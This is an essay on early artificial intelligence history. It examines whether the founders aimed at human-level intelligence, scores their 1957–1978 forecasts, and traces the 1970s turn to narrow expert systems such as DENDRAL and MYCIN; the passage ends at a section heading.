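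Researchers who hoped to find general principles in chess were aiming indirectly at human-level intelligence, so their work supports McCarthy's claim. Shannon hoped instead for useful specialised machines. In his 1950 paper on chess programming, he suggested that the techniques might lead to machines for designing circuits, translating languages or making military decisions.

### Why researchers measured machines against people

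Humans were the only known example of the kind of intelligence researchers wanted, so human performance was the obvious standard. Researchers could also give a person and a machine the same task and compare the results without needing a theory of intelligence. McCarthy also used this standard in his airport example, where asking what any competent person would already know let him tell common sense from an answer the programmer had built in.

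The standard did not specify which humans machines should be compared with. *Time Is*, a talk from September 1964, describes a disagreement about this among the speaker's colleagues. Some would call a machine intelligent if it outperformed at least one person, but the speaker pointed out that some people perform so badly that machines might already have done this. Others would accept only a machine that outperformed every human. The speaker despaired of getting them to agree.

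The standard also left open whether a machine had to work the way human minds do. Newell and Simon wanted to model human thinking. McCarthy cared about the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them, so he objected when Nilsson spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence. On his view, a machine could reach human level without researchers learning much about people from it.

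Human experience was also a bad guide to which problems would be hard for computers. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, suggest that the Dartmouth organisers trusted it too much. Computers already did mathematics that only very capable people could do, so there was no obvious reason to think parsing English would be much harder. Researchers later learned that many things people do without effort, such as seeing and moving about, take enormous amounts of computation. Armstrong and his co-authors thought the organisers should have expressed more uncertainty about which parts of their proposal would be difficult, though they did not find the proposal wildly overconfident for its time.

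Some people wanted to build machines more intelligent than humans. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, drafted in 1963, that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultra-intelligent machine", one that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He saw human-level intelligence as a stage on the way to that goal. In 1962 he had suggested that the main problem might be the first step, matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected the later steps, to a human baby and then a baby Newton, to be mostly a matter of expense.

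### Researchers with other aims

Machine translation had a practical aim from the start. In March 1947, less than two weeks after Turing's lecture, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener to ask whether a computer could translate. Weaver thought a translating machine would be worthwhile even if it handled only scientific material and its output was inelegant, as long as readers could understand it. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Its sponsors wanted to read Russian documents and did not need a machine that could do anything else.

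Machine translation researchers did run into the problem of general intelligence. Bar-Hillel, who had been MIT's first full-time researcher in the field, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible in practice because the machine would need a person's knowledge of the world. Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require at least "some primitive notion" of meaning. But this doesn't mean that researchers took up translation in order to build general intelligence. US agencies cut off most of the money after a critical report in 1966 because the translations were not good enough to be useful.

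J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wanted people and computers to work as partners. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), which Muehlhauser quotes at length, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares the way for insight. He also wanted computers to help in complex situations without relying on programs that fixed every step in advance. McCarthy later complained about a similar habit of leaving part of the job to humans.

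Licklider, the best-known advocate of computers as partners, conceded in the same paper that machines alone might one day do most of the thinking. He thought the partnership would be valuable in the interim, which he expected to last perhaps 15 years but possibly "10 or 500". Two years later he moved to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where he gave McCarthy what McCarthy called a "fairly moderate grant" for AI at Stanford.

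At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon agreed that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, although his reservations can make him look like another dissenter. He warned that the imitation might be very slow and that someone would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. He also thought that existing computers had the wrong basic design. They did one small operation at a time, and a single bad connection could ruin the result, whereas a brain has many neurons active at once and tolerates damage. Recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine, in which groups of components did a job together and no single part had a simple function.

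Modern neural networks resemble this description fairly closely, although engineers run them on precise digital chips. Shannon's doubts were about the machines available at the time, so he could still have wanted a machine as intelligent as a person. He also supplied some evidence for McCarthy. In 1963, after surveying work that included translation, he wrote that the projects were "all aimed at the general problem" of simulating a human or animal brain, at least in its behaviour. That seems to overstate the translators' aims, given what Weaver had asked for.

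Samuel is a better counterexample, because he attended the Dartmouth workshop and nobody disputes that he was an early AI researcher. When he introduced his checkers work in 1959, he gave the practical reason that making computers learn from experience should eventually save people much of the effort of detailed programming. He may also have had larger hopes, but his stated goal was not human-level intelligence.

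### How far the claim holds

McCarthy was largely right about the small group that founded the field. He, Newell and Simon all wrote or spoke of matching human abilities in general, and Minsky soon did too. Rochester's interest in originality is consistent with that aim. Shannon shared the general ambition but also valued specialised machines and pure engineering problems.

The claim is much weaker for a larger group of researchers. McCarthy recalled that the Dartmouth participants who mainly worked on other problems did not take up AI, and that those already in the field mostly continued with their own approaches. Several contributors to *Automata Studies* wrote about abstract machines without mentioning intelligence. Samuel had a practical reason for his work, and the machine translation researchers had customers for theirs.

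Brooks goes further than McCarthy and argues that all AI researchers, even in later decades, were "ultimately" interested in general human intelligence. His example is the "blocks world", a simplified setting of toy blocks used to study vision, language and planning. He says people worked on it because they thought it would help with the larger problem, not because they wanted to stack blocks. This is convincing for the blocks world, where the task had little use of its own, but less so for translation or labour-saving software, which people had good reason to want anyway.

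Whether all the early AI researchers shared the large goal depends on who counts as an AI researcher. McCarthy had picked the name to advertise that goal, so people who shared it were more likely to adopt the name. If only they count, and the translators and Licklider do not, the claim is true mainly because of how McCarthy named the field. On any broader definition, some early workers had limited goals well before the 1970s, and Weaver had described one in the same year as Turing's lecture.

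## The dates the pioneers gave, 1957 to 1978

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted machines to match the full range of human thinking, and in 1957 they began predicting when machines would achieve parts of that goal. Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good soon gave dates too. By 1977, John McCarthy would say only that human-level AI might take five to 500 years.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, looked up many of the original forecasts and often found that later accounts differed from them. In the table below, the implied date is the year of the forecast plus the number of years the forecaster gave, counting a "generation" as 25 to 30 years.

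| Who | Year | Claim | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Came true in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Critics will find "considerable aesthetic value" in a computer's music | 1967 | Missed; no agreed date since |
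| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories will be programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Never came true |
| Good | 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will duplicate the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | Missed |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be capable of "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" | "Within our lifetime" | Too hedged to score |
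| Good | 1962 | Machines will take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1964 | "Reasonable conversation" with a machine may be possible | 1974 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | Machines will master all but a few "compartments of intellect" | 1992–1997 | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Missed |
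| Minsky (he denied it) | 1970 | A machine with an average person's general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Missed |
| McCarthy | 1977 | Success will take "five to 500 years" | 1982–2477 | Still open |

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

Simon made the 1957 predictions on 14 November at a banquet in Pittsburgh. His audience worked in operations research, which applies mathematics to decisions such as how to schedule a factory. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

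Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which have numerical variables, a clear goal and a known method of calculation. Most of an executive's important decisions are not like this. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to choose words rather than numerical values. Simon claimed that researchers were beginning to understand how people solve such problems with heuristics (rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to), and that computers could use heuristics too.

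His examples were a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors, and the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems. He warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but he thought the field was moving fast enough to justify four predictions for the next ten years. He gave no date beyond a "visible future" for the larger goal of matching the human mind's range.

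The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue won in 1997. Three years before the deadline, Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that Simon still stood by all four predictions, although no chess program yet played much better than an advanced novice. Burck believed that nobody had devoted enough time or thought to the problem.

The theorem prediction is harder to date, because the date depends on what one means by "discover" and "important". The Logic Theory Machine found at least one proof that was shorter and more elegant than the published one, but the theorem was already known. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, but they designed the proof themselves and used a computer to check the many cases. A better candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians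 had failed to solve since the 1930s. William McCune's program EQP proved it in 1996. The program had proved an important theorem but not discovered it, since a person had posed the problem. AI systems have since gone well beyond this, so the prediction has come true.

Whether the music prediction came true depends on the taste of critics. In 1957 Simon said that a competent judge had found the music of the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, aesthetically interesting. Seven years later Burck reported that most people thought little of the *Illiac Suite* and that hearing it repeatedly tended to exasperate them. In the 1980s and 1990s the composer David Cope wrote programs that imitated Bach well enough to fool some audiences. Critics disagreed about how good the music was, and there is no obvious year in which they changed their minds.

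Simon's fourth prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about the properties of such programs, failed. Computer models did become important in research on memory and language, but most theories in psychology never took either form. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the phrase "or of qualitative statements" but omits the words limiting it to statements about programs, which Burck includes. Without that limit, the prediction would have been very safe, because many psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

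The mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the predictions almost at once in a letter to the journal that had published the talk. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarized his view of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". He was right that the dates, at least, were incorrect.

### What Simon meant by "any work"

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. It comes from a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" Many writers date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay in a book, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a history of early AI programs, says he made the prediction for 1985 in the late 1960s.

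Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was clearly forecasting anything like high-level machine intelligence, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep many jobs. He thought their greatest comparative advantage would remain in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving some unfamiliar problems and dealing with other people face to face.

Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, work should go to whoever is *relatively* best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. In Simon's example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time saves a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation, so while computers are scarce, a firm should use them for arithmetic. The share of bookkeepers in its workforce would fall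 and the share of stenographers would rise, even though a computer could do either job better.

So Simon could expect people to keep their jobs and still believe machines would be able to do all of them. Other parts of the essay suggest he did believe this. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's prediction that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would have the technical capability to replace people in every function of an organization. Simon also wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. He thought replacing the eyes, hands and legs was much further off.

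These passages make Muehlhauser's milder reading hard to accept, at least about what machines would be *able* to do. Whether Simon was forecasting high-level machine intelligence still depends partly on the definition. Grace and colleagues' definition includes cost, and Simon expected people to remain the economical choice for some tasks.

His forecast of technical ability was far off. But Langlois, writing in 2002, thought the essay's predictions about work had held up remarkably well, because machines had taken over tasks with a well-defined structure while people had moved towards jobs that needed judgement or flexible movement. That was long before language models could draft workplace documents such as a sick-leave policy.

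### Minsky's and Good's changing estimates

Minsky was usually more careful than his reputation suggests. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. Because he wrote "may", he would not have been wrong even if no machine had done so by then.

In 1964 he told Burck that there might be a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, but that "if we loaf, we may never have it". He also predicted that computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. This forecast is almost impossible to score, since computers were already better than people at arithmetic and by 1994 could also beat nearly everyone at chess.

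Minsky was more definite in 1967, when he said he was "convinced" that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Thirty years later, in 1997, nobody could reasonably have said that it had been, because machines still could not hold an ordinary conversation, understand a story as a child does or find their way around an unfamiliar house.

Good stated his uncertainty in numbers, so his changes of mind are easier to follow. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives

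20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 years and 20 × 1.5 = 30 years,

or 1972 to 1989, with 1979 as the central date. The guess applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Good expected people to set such a machine to work on designing a better one, after which there would "clearly" be an explosion of technical progress and nobody would need to work.

Good (1962) put the explosion in 1978 and estimated the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He was vaguer in his paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965), where he thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built before the end of the century. By 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10".

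In the eight years between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his central date by sixteen years. The comparison is a little rough because the first date was for a useful artificial brain and the second for an ultraintelligent machine, though he expected one to lead quickly to the other. He deserves some credit for revising his estimate. But even the latest year in his last range, 2004, was too early, and his ranges were much too narrow given that nobody knew how to build such a machine.

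### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, who may not have made it. On 20 November 1970 *Life* magazine published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", Brad Darrach's article about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level within months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

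According to Darrach, other researchers thought this timetable a little wishful, and many said they would need 15 years, but all agreed that such a machine was coming. He also mentioned computer engineers who thought this kind of talk was mostly "cybernetic hoopla".

Minsky denied the quotation, and in a 1997 interview he said that Darrach had made it up. Muehlhauser found accounts of the denial in two histories of AI, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, and both mention a written rebuttal. Muehlhauser didn't have the rebuttal and asked whether anyone still owned a copy.

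There are good reasons to distrust the article. It misspells Shakey, the robot's name, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach claimed that Shakey, with suitable equipment and instructions, could travel around the moon for months without direction from Earth, but Crevier wrote that it could barely manage a straight corridor. Darrach also described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Bertram Raphael, one of the institute's researchers, told McCorduck that they had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

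Minsky had an obvious motive for disowning an embarrassing forecast, and his account of his earlier views is not entirely reliable. In 1997 he said that he had believed in "realism", which he illustrated with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". This fits poorly with his 1967 statement that he was "convinced" a generation would be enough. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing McCarthy's remark is from 1981.

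Still, the forecast in *Life* is far more extreme than anything Minsky is known to have written. For it to be genuine, he would have had to shorten his estimate from a generation to at most eight years within three years, and then tell this to a reporter who got many other things wrong. A count of Minsky's failed forecasts should leave this one out and use the one from 1967, which he published himself.

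### McCarthy's five to 500 years

McCarthy's own version of the remark first appears in a 1977 article that Muehlhauser found. He said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, specifically "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article reported that he gave the same range for domestic robots.

The joke makes a serious claim that scientific discovery has to come before engineering. The Manhattan Project was a huge engineering effort that began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission. McCarthy thought AI still needed an equivalent discovery, so more money and people would not make it possible to predict a date.

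McCarthy may have been less cautious when he was younger. Hans Moravec later attributed a ten-year goal to him. That account is second-hand, but McCarthy himself said in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than its organisers had thought. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy's early expectations were close to Simon's and Minsky's.

### Dreyfus and the first step

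The most substantial early criticism of the field came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1965 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, published his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and thought that in each area programs had quickly succeeded with simple cases, and then progress had slowed or stopped.

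The optimists took the early successes as progress toward human-level AI. Dreyfus objected that success with simple cases does not show that the same methods will work on hard ones. A man who climbs a tree is closer to the moon than he was on the ground, but he won't get there by climbing taller trees. The alchemists of his title had also had real successes with chemicals, which encouraged them to think they would eventually make gold.

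This argument shows only that early success is weak evidence. The first step sometimes does lead to the goal, so Dreyfus also needed a reason to think that simple and hard problems differ in kind. He argued that a program can solve a simple problem by searching the possibilities with a few rules of thumb, but that a realistic problem has far too many possibilities, and the main difficulty is seeing which ones matter.

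Dreyfus thought that people notice what matters without going through a list of possibilities. A good chess player sees that part of the board looks weak before working out any moves, and a listener usually understands an ambiguous sentence from its context without considering the other meanings. If these abilities don't consist of following explicit rules, programmers won't reproduce them by adding more rules.

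AI researchers already had an answer to people who thought machine intelligence was impossible. Newell and Simon held that people, like computers, process information in ways that depend on their original design and what they have since taken in, and they saw no human creation that was clearly beyond a machine. John Kelly and Oliver Selfridge, whom Burck quoted a year before Dreyfus's report, compared researchers to pioneers who had tested their axes on twigs and could see no river of molten lava, meaning no obstacle that would make their tools useless in principle. But they conceded that the continent might be "two light-years across". That was most of what Dreyfus needed against the forecasters, because researchers who don't know how far they have to go can't predict when they will arrive.

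The direct replies to Dreyfus were mostly hostile. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, wrote a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. He made fun of Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus had mocked the weakness of earlier chess programs, and researchers enjoyed pointing out that an MIT program had beaten him in 1967. The joke was fair, but his loss had little bearing on his doubts about translation or general problem solving.

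Chess did count against Dreyfus's theory, though. Deep Blue reached the top level of chess through extensive search, with little like a grandmaster's sense of where to look. Dreyfus was right that people don't play this way, but he underestimated how well a machine could play using a different method.

Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read the report. He then concluded that its criticisms of 1960s AI were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly answered Dreyfus, and had often misrepresented him when they did. He admitted that he was reading with fifty years of hindsight and might not have found the report persuasive in 1965. He did not explain his reasons in detail, and some of the histories he consulted are much more critical of Dreyfus.

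Muehlhauser also noticed that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. Modern language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well. This refutes some of Dreyfus's claims as he worded them, but not what he apparently meant, because these models learn from examples instead of following rules of meaning that someone wrote down.

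### Why the optimists were wrong

Simon judged the pace of research from very few results, since the Logic Theory Machine was only about a year old in 1957. Researchers had also chosen problems that a program might be able to solve, so rapid progress on those problems was weak evidence of how quickly programs would solve others.

He also expected psychology to advance quickly. In his 1960 essay he predicted that an extensive, tested theory of human thinking would exist by the time machines could replace people in organizations. Such a theory would have greatly helped anyone trying to program a machine to think like a person, but it did not arrive. Harvey Newquist, a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that most early researchers thought they would overcome their ignorance of how people think "within a matter of years".

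Researchers probably also underestimated how much computing power they would need. Scientific American describes experts of the 1950s who believed computers needed only the right software to become the brains of autonomous robots within a decade or two. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser points out that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Nobody has shown that no program could make the 704 that intelligent, and McCarthy still held a similar view of old computers in 2007. But the programs that eventually won at chess and at the imitation game used far more computation.

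Even the more cautious researchers could be optimistic about dates. Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, insisted that a machine could do nothing until people understood the task well enough to instruct it. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Yet by Burck's account, Samuel thought that in about twenty years, or around 1984, business people might be discussing problems with computers almost as they did with other employees. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which Muehlhauser offers as an example of restraint, cites an Air Force study group that expected machines to do much thinking of military significance on their own by 1980.

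### How later accounts exaggerate

Muehlhauser places the peak of the excitement between 1956 and 1973, and thinks later writers exaggerate it. The vast majority of early AI publications gave no date. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky bet that the IBM 704 would one day read print faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. McCarthy had argued with Pierce at the same event without persuading him. In a 1972 survey of computer scientists in or near AI, only about a quarter expected human-level machines within twenty years.

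The famous failures therefore came from a few prominent people, and a collection of quotations is bound to favour those who gave dates over those who saw no basis for one. Checking the quotations can make a forecaster look more or less sensible. Minsky seems more moderate without the line from *Life*, but Simon's full essay is bolder than the sentence people usually quote, since he also expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving by 1970.

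## The turn to narrow, saleable systems in the 1970s

McCarthy's second claim was that AI with limited goals, as an industrial technology, "came along in the 1970s". The claim combines two changes that happened several years apart. During the 1970s, many researchers gave up on general problem-solvers and began writing specialised programs, partly because their funders wanted practical results and partly because the specialised programs worked better. Most companies that used these programs adopted them in the 1980s.

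### What the funders wanted

Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1964 the US agencies that paid for it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to find out what they were getting for about $20 million. John Pierce, whom McCarthy had failed to win over in 1961, chaired the committee. In 1966 it concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that there was no shortage of translators. The committee also wrote of machine translation of general scientific text that "none is in immediate prospect", a line Muehlhauser found in a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

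The ALPAC report showed AI researchers outside machine translation that a funder might judge their programs by comparing them with people who already did the job. Most machine translation researchers had never been aiming at general intelligence, so the report can't have turned them away from it.

American AI research depended mainly on money from ARPA. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a "direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress weakened the wording a year later, but ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972, kept pressing researchers for military applications.

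Nils Nilsson saw this firsthand at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) describes a program his group wrote to talk an apprentice through assembling an air compressor. The program held a plan of the whole job, divided into steps and substeps. If the apprentice asked how to do a step, it went through the substeps. On 23 April 1975 the group demonstrated it to J. C. R. Licklider, who had returned to DARPA and was impressed. The group proposed a version for repairing military jeep engines.

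A few days before that visit, Colonel David Russell, a DARPA program manager, had written to Licklider that he could not see how to defend the plan "as a near-term application". It would cost $2.2 million over three years. Russell replaced Licklider later that year and ended the project. DARPA moved the group's funding to database queries in English and to software for photo interpreters. Some of the researchers, including Nilsson, looked elsewhere for money to build expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. DARPA was by then rejecting even applied work far short of general intelligence, such as a program that helps to repair jeeps, if it would take too long to produce useful results.

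### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for a personal view of AI. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, he wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill 1972), which the council published in 1973. He found some respectable achievements in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but thought much less of the work meant to connect the two. He called this work "building robots", by which he meant building any machine or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job. He found the results for highly specialised programs somewhat encouraging, but a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". According to some of the histories Muehlhauser read, the government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

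While Lighthill was preparing the report, "able and respected scientists" wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare such predictions with the results of earlier ones. He also reported that people who had studied the work generally believed that highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large store of knowledge, would not arrive in the twentieth century.

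That was correct, but Lighthill was too pessimistic about some narrower tasks. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using programs that read handwritten cheques. He also thought money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". By 1976 Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, could recognise spoken sentences, but only those with a restricted grammar and a vocabulary of about a thousand words.

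In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out the field's main scientific subject, the structure of information and of problem solving, which he thought was largely the same for people, animals and machines. Lighthill had pointed out that a conventional control system could land an airliner better than a human pilot. McCarthy answered that such a system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, whereas a machine that had to find and land on a dirt strip, possibly with cows on it, would need AI.

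McCarthy conceded, however, that AI's practical contributions, while significant, were "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas. The programming language Lisp, for example, was useful in physics, but someone could have invented it without thinking about AI.

McCarthy refused to date human-level AI, but he did make a dated forecast about chess. In 1968 he bet David Levy, a Scottish chess master, that a program would beat Levy in a match within ten years. When Lighthill later complained that chess programs played only like an experienced amateur, McCarthy replied that he would lose £250 if they were no better by 1978. Levy won the bet.

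### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave one general explanation for the field's disappointments, the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has b choices at each step and must look d steps ahead, the number of possible paths is b^d, which grows exponentially with d. With 30 choices per step, about as many as in a typical chess position, and ten steps, there are

30^10 ≈ 5.9 × 10^14

paths. A computer that checked a million paths a second would need about 19 years. One that was a thousand times faster would finish in a week, but if the problem were just two steps longer, it would need about 17 years. Faster computers therefore do little for a program that tries everything.

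According to McCarthy, AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and they usually called a device that reduced it a "heuristic". If a heuristic narrows 30 choices to the three best at each step, ten steps give only 3^10 = 59,049 paths, which the computer can search in a fraction of a second. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

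Lighthill objected that effective heuristics contained a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. He thought the programmer had supplied the intelligence and the computer only speed and reliability. McCarthy replied that finding a way to represent such knowledge in a program was very difficult, and most researchers thought they had to solve that problem before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves. Whichever of them was right, anyone who wanted a working program soon had good reason to choose a small subject and collect what experts knew about it.

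### DENDRAL

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, had started doing this in 1965, well before the funding cuts. He wanted to model how scientists form theories from data and needed a specific task to study. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, suggested working out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules with a beam of electrons and sorts the fragments by mass. An experienced chemist can often infer from the masses how the atoms were connected.

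Lederberg had already devised a procedure, DENDRAL, that listed every possible arrangement of the atoms in a molecule without rings. Feigenbaum, Lederberg and their colleague Bruce Buchanan added rules from chemists to shorten the list. One rule identifies ketones, compounds in which a carbon atom within a carbon chain has an oxygen atom attached. In simplified form, the rule applies when the masses of two fragments add up to the molecule's mass plus 28.

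The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 12 + 16 = 28. The chain can break on either side of them, and they can stay with the larger piece each time, so adding the masses of those two pieces counts them twice. Butanone, for example, has a mass of 72 and produces fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100.

To show how much such rules could achieve, Nilsson gives the example of an amine with 14,715,813 possible structures. The program used the mass spectrum to reduce these to 1,284,792, then used data from a second instrument to reduce them to one. The researchers also wrote a simulation of the spectrometer so the program could predict the spectrum of each remaining candidate and compare it with the real one.

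Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and secondarily from its method of reasoning. The General Problem Solver was based on almost the opposite idea. Nilsson credits Feigenbaum's conclusion with drawing researchers towards "specific and highly constrained problems" and away from the general mechanisms of intelligence. Researchers therefore turned to narrow systems partly for scientific reasons, and probably would have done so to some extent without Mansfield or Lighthill. Lighthill called DENDRAL an excellent example of successful work, and McCarthy named it as an application that had always had "a specifically AI character".

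### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

In the early 1970s Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student at Stanford, began applying the same approach to medicine with Stanley Cohen, the medical school's head of clinical pharmacology. Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. It contained 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. Rule 36, in plain English, was:

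- **If** the organism is gram-negative (a standard dye test gives this result), it is shaped like a rod, and it grows without oxygen,
- **then** there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that ended in an identification, such as Rule 36, and then tried to establish each of their conditions. If another rule could supply a condition, MYCIN tried that rule. Otherwise it asked the doctor. When asked about the organism's shape, the doctor could type "why", and MYCIN would answer that it was trying to determine whether the organism was *Bacteroides*.

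The 0.6 is a "certainty factor", a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Doctors could attach certainty factors to their answers too. Suppose a doctor is sure of the dye test (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and nearly sure about oxygen (0.9). MYCIN took the weakest of the three and multiplied it by the factor for the rule:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

If a second rule then supported *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.5, that rule closed half of the remaining gap between 0.48 and certainty:

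0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

Shortliffe did not intend these numbers as probabilities. The experts behind Rule 36 would not necessarily have said there was a 40% chance that the organism was something else. But researchers later found that a slight variation of the method was equivalent to using probabilities and valid only under restrictive assumptions. If the two rules in the example relied on the same laboratory result, MYCIN would count that result twice and assign its conclusion too high a number. Programmers had to adjust existing factors by hand as they added rules, which became harder as systems grew.

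MYCIN still gave good advice on the cases its developers tested. For an evaluation published in 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues at Stanford collected prescriptions for ten meningitis cases from MYCIN and nine human sources, including five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty. Eight outside experts then judged the prescriptions without knowing where they came from. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable, and between 42.5% and 62.5% of each specialist's.

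Eight experts rated each prescriber on ten cases, so MYCIN's 65% is 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist's 62.5% is 50. These results suggest that MYCIN could choose antibiotics for meningitis about as well as specialists could, but with only ten cases, a difference of two ratings is no reason to think it was better. The experts often disagreed with one another, so even a very good prescriber would have struggled to get close to 100%.

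Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A consultation meant typing answers to a long series of questions, the program had no connection to hospital records, and nobody knew who would be responsible if it made a mistake. Its design was a more lasting contribution. The medical rules were separate from the part of the program that applied them, so William van Melle could remove the medical knowledge and leave an empty system, EMYCIN. Other people filled it with rules for subjects as different as tax planning and structural engineering. Having a reusable system made expert systems much easier to turn into products.

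### From laboratories to companies

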